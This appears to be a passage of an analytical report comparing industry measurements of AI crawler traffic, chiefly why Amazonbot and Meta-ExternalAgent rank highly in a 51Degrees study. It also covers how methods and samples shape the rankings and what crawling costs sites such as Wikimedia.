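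Meta kept its lead in the third quarter. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that Meta's two crawlers made 12.4 billion of nearly 25 billion requests, or 49.7%. ClaudeBot ranked fourth, ahead of GPTBot. Neither DataDome's report nor Pogorelec's article gives a figure for Amazonbot.

Cloudflare sees a much larger part of the web than 51Degrees does. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that its network handles an average of more than 81 million requests per second for millions of sites and other web properties. Cloudflare's *How to detect AI crawlers* ranks Googlebot first among all bots in 2026, Meta-ExternalAgent second and GPTBot third.

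TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) collected crawler shares for April to June 2026 from Cloudflare's statistics service, Cloudflare Radar. Googlebot made 27.5% of requests by AI and search crawlers, ClaudeBot 13.9%, Meta-ExternalAgent 12.7% and GPTBot 10.2%. Amazonbot came eighth with 5.1%. 51Degrees left Googlebot out of its count. Without Googlebot, Meta-ExternalAgent's share of the Cloudflare requests would rise to about 18% and Amazonbot's to 7%. Together they would have about a quarter of the requests, compared with 63% of AI bot sessions in the 51Degrees data.

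Digital Applied (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for May 2026 as 27.3% for Googlebot, 11.5% for GPTBot and 9.7% for ClaudeBot. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that Meta was second to Google in Cloudflare's ranking of companies that month, with 15.9% of requests by verified bots, meaning those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed. Meta's share includes bots unrelated to AI, such as the one that prepares link previews.

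Amazonbot does better in Known Agents' ranking of training crawlers. In November 2026, ClaudeBot made 22.6% of page views in that category, Meta-ExternalAgent 15.2% and Amazonbot 12.3%. PetalBot, a search crawler run by the Chinese device maker Huawei, was the busiest AI bot of any kind, and Amazonbot was fifth. Together, Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent made only about 13% of all AI bot page views.

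Several measurements from 2025 put OpenAI ahead of Meta. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit found that OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, was about five times as active in late 2025 as the next busiest bot, which was Meta's. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the security company HUMAN attributed 69.1% of AI traffic in 2025 to OpenAI, 16.3% to Meta and 10.8% to Anthropic. Amazon is not among HUMAN's top five companies, but those five companies' shares add up to exactly 100%, so HUMAN may have calculated the shares among those five alone or not counted Amazonbot as AI traffic.

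Fastly, by contrast, found Meta well ahead. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Meta accounted for about 60% of the AI crawler traffic Fastly measured in the third quarter of that year. In an earlier Fastly report, also covered by SiliconANGLE, Meta had 52%, Google 23% and OpenAI 20%, which left at most 5% for Amazon and everyone else. Akamai's (2025) list of its six largest AI bots by volume that November included Meta-ExternalAgent but not Amazonbot.

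| Source and period | Sites | What it counts | Leader | Amazonbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51Degrees, year to 29 May 2026 | Its clients and partners | Sessions by 72 AI-related bots | Amazonbot | First |
| DataDome, April–June 2026 | More than 400 enterprises | Requests by AI bots | Meta-ExternalAgent | No figure |
| Cloudflare, April–June 2026 | Millions of web properties | Requests by AI and search crawlers | Googlebot, then ClaudeBot | Eighth |
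| Known Agents, November 2026 | More than 5,000 websites | Page views by AI bots | PetalBot, then ClaudeBot | Fifth |
| TollBit, late 2025 | Mainly publishers | Visits by AI bots | ChatGPT-User | Not in the top two |
| HUMAN, 2025 | Its customers | AI-driven traffic, by company | OpenAI | No figure |
| Fastly, July–September 2025 | Its customers | AI crawler traffic, by company | Meta | No figure |
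| Akamai, November 2025 | Its customers | AI bots by volume | Order unclear | Not in the top six |

### How quickly the rankings change

Cloudflare's older figures show that crawlers' shares can change a lot in a year. Between July 2024 and July 2025, Amazonbot's share of AI and search crawling fell from 10.2% to 5.9%, while Meta-ExternalAgent's rose from 0.9% to 7.5%. Among AI bots alone, Amazonbot was second in July 2024 with 26.4%, behind Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, with 37.3%. A year later, Amazonbot was fourth and Bytespider's share had fallen to 5.8%.

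Cloudflare found that Amazonbot made 35% fewer requests in May 2025 than in May 2024, while GPTBot made roughly four times as many. So Amazonbot's share didn't fall only because other bots grew faster.

According to TechnologyChecker, Amazonbot's share of the AI and search crawling measured by Cloudflare fell from 6.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.1% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 7.0% in the third. The second-quarter low doesn't support the possible rise in Amazonbot's share by the end of May 2026 seen in 51Degrees' single-day count.

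The ranking of AI bots can change from one month to the next. On Cloudflare's network, ClaudeBot was ahead of GPTBot in April 2026, by 11.7% to 9.8%, but behind it in May. On DataDome's network, Meta's lead was new. DataDome reports that ChatGPT-User was the top AI bot in the first quarter, although Meta-ExternalAgent was ahead in February, with nearly 25% of traffic from the top AI bots against 19.1% for ChatGPT-User. In the second quarter, ChatGPT-User's requests fell by 6% while those of Meta's two crawlers doubled.

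Rankings have changed fastest among AI agents. In May 2026, Perplexity's Comet browser made 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet's share had fallen to 3.6% by October, while Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September, made 59%. Meta and OpenAI together made 89% of requests by these agents.

DataDome recorded 58 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, compared with nearly 25 billion from all AI bots over the quarter. The agentic browser figure neither supports nor contradicts the 51Degrees ranking because it excludes crawlers, which are far more numerous.

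### Why the rankings differ

51Degrees counts sessions, Known Agents counts page views, and DataDome and Cloudflare count requests. Suppose one crawler makes ten sessions of 500 requests each and another makes 1,000 sessions of one request each. The second crawler makes 100 times as many sessions but only a fifth as many requests.

This doesn't easily explain Amazonbot's position. If Amazonbot fetches unusually many pages per visit, as Known Agents found, it should rank higher by requests than by sessions, but it ranks lower. One possible explanation is that Amazonbot uses many IP addresses, which may have inflated its session count.

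#### Which bots count

OpenAI's rank depends heavily on whether a ranking includes fetchers. On Known Agents' sites, ChatGPT-User makes 72% of page views by fetchers and coding tools, but GPTBot makes less than 6% of page views by training crawlers. OpenAI therefore ranks first among fetchers but far down the list of training crawlers. HUMAN included ChatGPT-User in OpenAI's 69%, whereas Fastly's figure for Meta covers only crawlers.

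Fetchers don't explain all of the disagreement. In Fastly's earlier report, crawlers made nearly 80% of AI bot traffic and fetchers made the rest, so Meta's 52% of crawling would be about 42% of the total. Meta would still lead on Fastly's network even if every fetcher belonged to OpenAI, whose total would then be about 36%. Missing fetchers also can't explain why OpenAI's share is tiny in the 51Degrees study but 69% in HUMAN's data. Based on the daily counts for 29 May, OpenAI could have made at most about 1.7% of all sessions, well below Amazonbot's share.

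A bot's rank can also change when a measuring service starts to recognise it. TechnologyChecker found that Anthropic's share of Cloudflare's verified-bot requests jumped from below 2.6% in May 2026 to 12.7% in June. It suspects that Cloudflare had begun to verify Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, which appeared near the top of the table that month. Verification may also explain why Cloudflare's own page, which covers only verified bots, ranks GPTBot third and doesn't list ClaudeBot, although ClaudeBot led GPTBot over the second quarter as a whole.

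Labels can also change later. When TechnologyChecker first looked up August 2026 on Cloudflare Radar, crawling for search made up 16.5% of AI crawler requests. On 1 October, the figure for the same month was 8.4% because Cloudflare had moved requests from its search category to its training category.

Spoofing seems to matter less. Meta-ExternalAgent was the most impersonated AI bot on DataDome's network, with 16.4 million fake requests. But PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%, so the rate for Meta's crawler must have been lower. That is much lower than the one in eight that Known Agents' rounded figures suggest, and too low to affect Meta's rank.

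#### Whose websites

Different kinds of websites attract different crawlers. Cloudflare found that Amazonbot was the second busiest AI bot on computer and electronics sites, where it and GPTBot together did over 40% of the crawling. On news sites, each of the top five bots did between 14.9% and 17.4%. 51Degrees works with technology companies and publishers, among others, and a sample with many large technology sites would raise Amazonbot's share.

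None of these companies measured a random sample of websites, and the other samples are skewed in different ways. More than 95% of the AI traffic that HUMAN measured in 2025 went to retail, media and travel sites. TollBit works with publishers, whose articles a fetcher is likely to look up when someone asks an assistant about the news. Known Agents states that its own websites are not a random sample.

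#### Blocked visits

Some counts include visits that a website refuses. Cloudflare's servers sit between visitors and the websites it protects, so they can record a request even when they block it. According to TechnologyChecker, 49% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network succeeded in the second quarter of 2026. Another 36% received error codes from a group that covers both refusals and missing pages, so not all of them were blocked. 51Degrees' software runs on the website's own servers or is called from them, so it would not normally record a request that a firewall had already stopped.

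Cloudflare's customers may also block more crawlers than most websites do. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that the company blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Blocking reduces the number of requests from a crawler that gives up after a refusal, but may increase the number from one that keeps retrying.

Blocking is unlikely to explain Amazonbot's lead over its rivals in the 51Degrees study. Known Agents checked the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading websites and found that 17.8% blocked Amazonbot and 22.6% blocked ClaudeBot. If both crawlers obeyed these files, Amazonbot could visit about 6% more of the sites than ClaudeBot, but on 29 May 51Degrees counted 22 times as many visits from Amazonbot.

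#### Adding up sites or averaging them

Two companies could publish different rankings from identical data. Suppose a crawler makes 10% of the 1,000,000 sessions on one large site and 1% of the sessions on nine small sites with 10,000 sessions each.

Pooling the sites gives the crawler's share of all traffic. The crawler made 100,000 sessions on the large site and 900 on the nine small ones, or 100,900 out of 1,090,000, which is 9.3%. Averaging the crawler's share on each site shows what happens on a typical site, and gives (10% + 9 × 1%) ÷ 10 = 1.9%.

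The choice between pooling and averaging can reverse a ranking. If a second crawler made 2% of sessions on each of the ten sites, its share would be 2% by either method. That would put it far behind the first crawler in the pooled ranking but slightly ahead in the averaged one.

Known Agents averages figures across its sites, while Cloudflare and DataDome pool requests from all of theirs. 51Degrees probably pooled its data too, since press reports describe its results as shares of three billion visits. If so, a few very large sites could have determined the ranking.

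Akamai reports that its 20 customers with the most AI bot traffic accounted for a disproportionate share of the total and for most of its growth in December 2025. It says daily requests grew by 185 million, or 1.42 times, across all customers, and by 203 million, or 1.25 times, among the top 20. These figures can't all be right, because they would give the top 20 more traffic than all customers combined. If Akamai accidentally swapped the two multipliers, the top 20 received about three quarters of its AI bot requests.

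### How much traffic comes from AI bots?

Estimates of AI bots' share of traffic range from about 3% to 13%. The highest is the 51Degrees figure for May 2026.

| Source and period | AI bots' share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| 51Degrees, May 2026 | 13% | Sessions |
| Known Agents, November 2026 | About 10% | Page views |
| Cloudflare, April–June 2026 | Less than 10% | All requests |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | 4.2% | Requests for web pages |
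| TollBit, late 2025 | About 3% | Visits by people and AI bots |

The 10% is calculated from two Known Agents figures rather than published directly. Bots make 34% of page views on its sites, and 29% of bot traffic is AI-related, which gives 0.34 × 0.29 = 9.9%. This is close to the 9% to 10% that 51Degrees might have reported if it had excluded AhrefsBot and BingBot, which Known Agents doesn't count as AI bots.

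The Cloudflare figure for 2026, 9.8% of requests, is an upper limit on the share made by verified AI bots. AI crawlers, AI search bots and AI assistants made 29.6% of requests by verified bots, and bots of every kind made 33.2% of all requests. If Cloudflare had verified every bot, the AI bots' share would be 0.296 × 0.332 = 9.8%. Many bots are unverified, so the actual share is smaller. For 2025, Search Engine Journal reports Cloudflare's finding that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages, with a range from 2.4% to 6.4% during the year. Googlebot made a further 4.5%.

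TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, or about 3% of the two combined. The ratio was one to 200 at the start of that year, so a figure for May 2026 would probably be higher than 3%. However, 51Degrees also includes other bots in its total, and doing the same with TollBit's data would lower its percentage.

Estimates for bots of all kinds vary even more. Cloudflare attributed 32.6% of all requests in May 2026 to bots, close to Known Agents' 34% of page views. Fastly's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 29%, well below the 49% that Benjamin cites from the same company. eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* reports that the security company Thales put bots at 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025. An executive at HUMAN told MediaPost that about half of the traffic the company sees comes from machines (*Human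 Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026).

Companies that sell bot protection may see more bots because they guard login pages, checkouts and other targets that attract automated attacks. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook quoted in Fortune (2026), says the discrepancies arise because there is no standard method and no provider can see the whole web.

#### What Cloudflare's 57.4% means

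Cloudflare's data shows that bots make about 57.4% of requests for HTML, the main file of a web page. That figure covers all bots, including search crawlers, monitoring tools and scrapers. MediaPost's article on the 51Degrees study cites it incorrectly as the share of global web requests made by "agentic AI bots", which makes the 13% from 51Degrees look far too low.

Hello Partner (2026) described the statistic correctly in June, when it was 57.2%. The confusion probably began when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that AI agents were growing so fast that bots had overtaken people online. He was explaining the cause of the growth, but the next day SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the whole 57.4% to "agentic bots", three months before MediaPost made the same mistake. In March, the HUMAN executive had said agents made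 up about 2% of the traffic his company observed.

Bots make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests because a person's browser also loads a page's images, scripts and fonts, and many crawlers don't. In June 2026, bots made about 57% of Cloudflare's HTML requests but only 35% of requests of all kinds. These figures are consistent if each page a person opens leads to about two and a half times as many requests as each page a bot opens.

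### Meta's rank is more secure than Amazon's

Meta ranks high in measurements that use different methods and cover different customers. Meta-ExternalAgent is first among AI bots on DataDome's network, second or third among all crawlers on Cloudflare's in the middle quarters of 2026, and second among training crawlers on Known Agents' sites. But its share varies widely. It accounted for 30% of AI bot requests in DataDome's second-quarter count and about 7% of AI bot page views in Known Agents' index.

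Only the 51Degrees study puts Amazon first. The next table compares that study with Known Agents' data, converted into shares of all page views by people and bots. The conversion is approximate, and the two datasets cover different periods.

| Bot | 51Degrees, share of sessions | Known Agents, share of page views |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| AhrefsBot | 2.3% | 2.1% |
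| BingBot | 1.35% | 2.9% |
| ClaudeBot | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's search bot | 0.09% | 0.5% |

Amazonbot's share is about seven times as large in the 51Degrees study as in the other data, and Meta-ExternalAgent's is about four times as large, while ClaudeBot's and the OpenAI search bot's are each about a fifth as large. A difference in scale alone doesn't explain these gaps, because AhrefsBot has nearly the same share in both. The totals for all AI bots, 13% and about 10%, are similar even though different bots make up most of each.

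A few large sites that Amazonbot visits heavily could produce this pattern. If Amazonbot made 0.6% of sessions on sites with half of 51Degrees' traffic, it would need to make 7.6% on the other half to reach 4.1% overall. Amazon may therefore be first on the sites that 51Degrees monitors but not on most websites.

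## Why might Amazon and Meta crawl so much?

Amazon and Meta state what their crawlers are for, but their guides for site owners don't include how many pages the crawlers fetch or why they need so many, so any explanation of the volume is an inference. 51Degrees suggests that companies that crawl less already have most of the web's content, but this explanation fits the evidence badly. Meta's late start and its work on AI search could explain much of its crawling. Amazon's lead is harder to explain and may have more to do with the websites in the study than with Amazon's plans.

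### The two companies' crawlers

Amazon's guide, last modified on 26 October 2026, lists three bots. Meta listed five in May, and Pritchett found the same five in December (*Meta-ExternalAgent*, 2026).

| Crawler | Stated purpose | Does the company say it may train AI models on the pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Improving Amazon's products and services | Yes |
| Amzn-SearchBot | Improving search in Amazon's products, including Alexa | No, Amazon rules it out |
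| Amzn-User | Fetching live information for a user's question, for example to Alexa | No, Amazon rules it out |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training AI models, or improving products by indexing content directly | Yes |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improving Meta AI's search results | Not mentioned |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetching links at a user's request, and testing and improving AI agents | Not mentioned |
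| Meta-ExternalAds | Improving advertising and business products | Not mentioned |
| FacebookExternalHit | Preparing previews of shared links | Not mentioned |

Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent, the top two bots in the 51Degrees ranking, are the only ones on the list whose stated purposes include model training. Amazon says only that it "may" train models on what Amazonbot collects.

Amazon also runs bots that aren't listed in its guide. Known Agents' *What is Amazonbot?* mentions AmazonBuyForMe, which gathers product information from other companies' shops, and bedrockbot, which crawls selected pages for AI applications built on Amazon's Bedrock service.

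### Two press claims about the crawlers

In its article on the study, MediaPost wrote that Amazonbot helps improve Alexa, the shopping assistant Rufus and product search. Amazon's current guide connects Alexa with Amzn-SearchBot and Amzn-User instead, and doesn't mention Rufus. The Alexa claim probably comes from an older description of Amazonbot, which still appears in directories such as Promptwatch's *Amazonbot*. That claim may have been correct during the study year, since Amazon changed its guide five months after the year ended. The phrase "products and services" is also broad enough to include Alexa.

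Rufus was already out of date when the article appeared in September. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported on 13 May that a tool called Alexa for Shopping was replacing it. But Rufus was in service for nearly all of the study year.

PPC Land goes too far in its other claim, that Meta "separates nothing", so a publisher can't appear in Meta AI's answers while staying out of its training data. A publisher can block Meta-ExternalAgent and allow Meta-WebIndexer, which Meta says helps it cite and link to pages in Meta AI's responses. But Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent for both training and indexing, and a publisher can't allow one without the other.

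### Have OpenAI and Anthropic already copied the web?

According to MediaPost, 51Degrees assumes that low crawler numbers suggest a mature technology whose developers have already collected most of the information they need. Benjamin offers a similar explanation for OpenAI's low share. This makes some sense because a company can keep its copy of a page and train many models on it, so one might expect a training crawler to be busiest in its early years.

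Meta's history fits this explanation. Its crawler appeared in July 2024, eleven months after OpenAI's GPTBot, and the crawler's share of crawling on Cloudflare's network grew about eightfold in a year. Fortune (2024) took the launch as a sign that Meta's own vast data might no longer be enough.

Amazon's history doesn't fit the idea that heavy crawling is a phase companies grow out of. Amazonbot was already the second busiest AI bot on Cloudflare's network in July 2024, so Amazon had been copying pages on a large scale for at least ten months when the study year began. If heavy crawling is such a phase, Amazon should have been closer to the end of it than Meta.

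OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have finished collecting training data either. Anthropic's ClaudeBot ranks first among training crawlers in Known Agents' index, ahead of Meta's and Amazon's. OpenAI's GPTBot still made about 10% of AI and search crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in spring 2026, a year after OpenAI had supposedly collected most of the web. Fortune reported in July 2026 that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although that share was shrinking.

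The AI search company Perplexity doesn't fit this reasoning well. It accounted for 0.04% of sessions in 51Degrees' figures, less than half of OpenAI's share, which would make it the more mature of the two. A simpler explanation is that Perplexity buys access to another company's index. In *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, Huang names the supplier as Brave, which makes a web browser.

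Search engines are a problem for the theory too. Google and Microsoft have had decades to copy the web, yet Googlebot is the busiest crawler on Cloudflare's network, and BingBot made far more visits than ClaudeBot in the study. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that a search index needs fresh pages and a training collection doesn't, but that would mean a crawler's purpose matters more than how long its operator has been crawling.

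Lester (2025), a data scientist at Akamai, used the same argument to explain why Meta crawls so little, rather than why its rivals crawl less than Meta. In *AI Pulse*, Lester found that Google and Meta made less AI bot traffic on Akamai's network than people might expect, and reasoned that these companies had been cataloguing the internet for years and already had most of the data they needed. Testing the argument would require knowing what data each company already holds, and neither analyst provides that information.

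### Signs that both companies want more pages

Site owners who let Amazonbot in may qualify for Amazon Content Partners, a programme that provides free hosting credits and an extra 1% commission on eligible sales. Amazon would have little reason to offer this if it already had all the pages it wanted. The offer names Amazonbot, which collects pages that may be used for AI training, rather than Amzn-SearchBot.

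Meta has tried to widen its rights by contract. In October 2026, it announced terms that let it crawl websites connected with its business users and train its products on the content (Southern, 2026, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*). Advertisers had already granted Meta similar rights. The new terms apply to anyone who uses Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp for business, according to Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*. Ten days after the announcement, following complaints to EU and UK regulators, Meta postponed the terms but left the permission to crawl unchanged (Southern, 2026, *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites*).

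Leaked internal documents suggest that Meta's collection was already very broad. PPC Land reports that the documents, given to Drop Site News in August 2025, list about six million websites, including some 100,000 of the most visited domains.

Meta's spending has also grown. The company expected to spend up to $40 billion in 2024, mostly on AI infrastructure and related costs. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, forecast capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said Meta uses a substantial amount of its computing power to train models because it aims to be a leading lab. Neither mentioned web crawling in their prepared remarks.

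This is only indirect evidence about the crawlers. A company can spend ten times as much on training without fetching more pages, by training larger models on the text it already has or training on the same text for longer.

### One crawler for several products

Amazonbot may crawl so much because several parts of Amazon rely on it. Known Agents says it builds an index for products including Alexa, Kindle and Amazon Shopping. Meta-ExternalAgent also crawls for more than one purpose, covering both training and indexing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use separate bots for such tasks. A company that does all its crawling with one bot will place higher in a ranking of individual bots than one that splits the same amount among three.

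This probably exaggerates the gap between Amazon and OpenAI, but most of the gap would remain even if the study's figure included all of OpenAI's bots. Amazon and Meta have separate search crawlers too. Sharing a crawler should reduce a company's total crawling, since one copy of a page can serve every product that needs it.

### New indexes for AI search

An AI assistant that answers questions about news or prices needs recent copies of web pages. The company behind it can pay for access to someone else's search index or build its own. Building one requires crawling a large part of the web repeatedly.

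Meta seems to be building its own search index. Reuters' *Meta builds AI search engine to cut Google, Bing reliance* (2024) cited a report by The Information that Meta wanted to rely less on Google and Bing. A Meta team had been indexing the web for at least eight months by then, according to The Decoder, and a person familiar with the plan said the index could serve as a backup if Google or Microsoft ended their agreements with Meta.

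Between the first and second quarters of 2026, requests by Meta-ExternalAgent grew 74% and those by Meta-WebIndexer grew 163%, according to DataDome figures reported by Search Engine Journal. Based on these rates and the second-quarter request counts, Meta's two crawlers added about 4.6 billion requests. That is more than four fifths of the increase from all AI bots on DataDome's network, which was about 5.5 billion.

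Meta's search crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, then rose from 2.2% of AI crawler requests in mid-July to 37.8% on 9 August, according to an analysis of crawl logs cited by PPC Land. On 10 August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Meta/Facebook Crawling Web & May Be Building Search Engine* (2026) reported that the developer Pieter Levels had found Meta's bots across his sites. Levels alleged that Meta wants its own index so that its AI's searches don't pass through Google, which could learn from them. His screenshots show that Meta was crawling, but the motive is his guess.

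By September, Meta-WebIndexer was more active than Meta-ExternalAgent on DataDome's network. Pogorelec reports this as a sign of continued investment in AI answers. Demand for those answers is growing. Zuckerberg said in July that 60% more people were using Meta AI each day than before the company rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model.

AI search explains Meta's traffic in late 2026 well, but the summer surge came after the study year had ended, and the 2.9% in the study belongs to Meta-ExternalAgent, not the search crawler. AI search therefore explains the 51Degrees result only if Meta-ExternalAgent was doing much of the indexing before Meta-WebIndexer took over. Meta's description of Meta-ExternalAgent is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

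Amazon has similar plans for its assistant. RTTNews reports that tens of millions of people have access to Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, and that Amazon has opened a website where people can chat with it. Alexa for Shopping now answers queries in Amazon's main search bar and is free to any signed-in US customer, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up*.

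PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon's search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day on the site, a database of American donors with 1.5 million pages. At that rate, it could copy the entire site in 13 days. Site owners can expect the crawler to keep coming back, with bursts of visits when Amazon refreshes the index, according to Dark Visitors' *What is Amzn-SearchBot?*.

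However, Amazonbot, not Amzn-SearchBot, made 4.1% of the visits in the study. Alexa's needs would explain Amazonbot's lead only if Amazonbot still did much of Alexa's crawling during the study year.

### Sweeps and repeat visits

Known Agents describes Amazonbot as making high-volume sweeps across many pages. Its traffic may stay heavy throughout a sweep and then stop entirely. If a sweep was under way on 29 May, that day's count would be unusually high, but a twelve-month average would smooth out most of the peaks.

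The description is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Known Agents' *What is meta-externalagent?* has the same sentences with only the name changed. They are probably standard text for training crawlers rather than observations of Amazonbot. The statement Brooker quotes, that Amazonbot fetches far more pages per visit than a search crawler, may have the same origin.

There is better evidence that crawlers in general fetch the same pages repeatedly. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare found more than half of bot crawling retrieves pages that haven't changed. PatronView's owner watched AhrefsBot and similar marketing crawlers copy every page of his site "over and over". A crawler's traffic can therefore be high even if its operator already has nearly all the pages. This is another reason not to treat low traffic as a sign of maturity.

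Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, seems to request the same pages repeatedly more than Anthropic's ClaudeBot does. Bernstein (2026), a consultant, cites Cloudflare figures for January 2026 in which Googlebot reached 2.99 times as many distinct pages as Meta-ExternalAgent and 1.70 times as many as ClaudeBot. ClaudeBot therefore reached 1.76 times as many pages as Meta's crawler (2.99 ÷ 1.70). Yet the two made similar numbers of requests on Cloudflare's network that spring. ClaudeBot made 13.9% of the total and Meta-ExternalAgent made 12.7%. If their shares were about the same in January, Meta's crawler made roughly 1.6 times as many requests for each distinct page.

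An older comparison with OpenAI points the same way. In the Fastly report that SiliconANGLE covered in August 2025, Meta made far more crawler requests than OpenAI, but GPTBot had the widest reach, visiting 95% of the domains in the data. OpenAI may have made fewer requests because it already had the rest of those sites' content, as 51Degrees supposes, or because it was more selective from the start. Amazonbot doesn't appear in either comparison, so it's unclear whether repeat visits explain its numbers.

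### Other ways to get pages

A company that licenses articles, rents an index or hires a scraper needs to make fewer visits under its own name. If OpenAI and Anthropic used these methods much more than Amazon and Meta did, the ranking would partly reflect how each company gets its data.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all license content from publishers, so licensing no longer looks like a real difference between them. In 2025, eMarketer described Meta as cautious about such deals, with only a Reuters agreement from 2024, while OpenAI had signed News Corp, Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith. But Amazon had a deal with the New York Times by then, and Meta signed CNN, Fox News, Le Monde Group and others in December 2025. In March 2026, Meta added News Corp, for up to $50 million a year, in a deal that covers both AI answers and training. Licences from a few dozen large publishers also can't explain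 why OpenAI's bots would stay away from the websites of shops, banks and phone companies, which the study also covered.

Renting a search index doesn't neatly separate the heavy crawlers from the other companies either, since Brave's customers include Meta as well as Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere. But renting does explain how an AI search company can have very little crawler traffic of its own.

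Outside scrapers could make the largest difference, and they are the hardest to check. Fortune reports that scraper traffic grew 597%, far faster than traffic from training crawlers. Digiday describes a grey market of scraping services and shared proxies that makes it nearly impossible to trace a crawl to a particular AI company.

### Does Amazon visit the study's sites more than others?

51Degrees' clients include retailers, and Amazon has an interest in other shops' prices and products. If the sample included many shops, Amazonbot's share may be higher in the study than on the web as a whole.

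Known Agents' data doesn't support this version of the idea. The site categories that Amazonbot visits most are arts and entertainment, law and government, internet and telecom, food and drink, and news. Shopping isn't among them, though it is in Meta-ExternalAgent's top five. Amazon also has AmazonBuyForMe to read product pages on other shops' sites.

The mix of sites may still explain Amazon's lead, though not because of the shops. 51Degrees lists telecoms and media among its client industries, and these correspond to two of Amazonbot's top five categories. The mix of sites is the best explanation for why Amazonbot ranks first only in the 51Degrees study, because a company's plans for its AI models would affect its traffic on every network. But there is no direct evidence for this explanation, since 51Degrees hasn't published results by industry.

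### What data would settle the question?

Each explanation predicts something different about the traffic.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Rivals have finished collecting | Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent mostly fetch pages they have never copied before, and ClaudeBot and GPTBot rarely do |
| One crawler serves several products | The gap between companies shrinks sharply when all of each company's bots are added together |
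| New AI search indexes | Visits concentrate on pages that change often, such as news and prices |
| Repeat visits | Many requests for each distinct page, most of them for unchanged pages |
| The mix of sites in the study | Amazonbot leads in some industries and falls well behind in others |

Large networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai could check the first four explanations, because they see which page each bot requests and often whether that page has changed. Purchases from outside suppliers wouldn't appear in this traffic under the buyer's name, so the AI companies would have to disclose them. 51Degrees could test the last explanation itself by publishing the shares of Amazonbot and its rivals for each client industry, including telecoms, media and retail.

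## What do the visits cost websites, and what do they bring back?

James Rosewell, the chief executive of 51Degrees, told MediaPost that publishers pay for the bandwidth AI bots use and also lose readers, who get their answers from AI instead. Both problems exist, but a ranking of crawlers doesn't measure either one. Bandwidth is cheap for most websites, although crawlers strain some sites badly in other ways. The best-documented loss of readers involves Google's search results, and 51Degrees left Google's search crawler out of its count.

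### Why a crawler can cost more than a reader

Large websites usually keep copies of popular pages on servers near their readers. Sending a page from this store, called a cache, uses few resources. If the page isn't there, the request goes to the main data centre, which looks the page up or builds it. People mostly read the same popular pages, but a crawler goes through everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, so it misses the cache much more often.

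The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has measured how much of its traffic comes from bots. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. Per page view, bots therefore generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people did. This comparison is rough because the 65% may include requests that don't count as page views.

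Large files add to the cost. Wikimedia's media library, Commons, holds 144 million images, videos and other files, and the bandwidth used to download them grew 50% between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Mueller and colleagues attribute the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

A site also needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate from Wikimedia's servers. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and some of its internet connections were full for about an hour. People caused that surge, but bots had already raised everyday traffic, which left less spare capacity to handle it.

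Wikimedia's account doesn't give Amazon's or Meta's share of this traffic, though both companies now pay the foundation for access, according to *Mining the commons*. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller), the foundation's staff note that crawling may be repeated because several teams at one large company each take the same data, sometimes without the company knowing.

Wikimedia may have caused some of the strain itself. A Wikipedia contributor, HaeB, wrote in reply to the article that the foundation had offered no bulk download of Commons files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one by one. Mueller answered that bots also scrape text that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, and that companies probably prefer a tool that works on any website. If she is right, a bulk download of the images would help only with crawlers whose operators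 are considerate enough to use it.

### Sites with fewer resources

Open-source software projects often run large public websites on small budgets. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many struggle with aggressive AI crawlers. Their code archives are hard to serve to crawlers because the software may have to build a separate page for every past version of every file.

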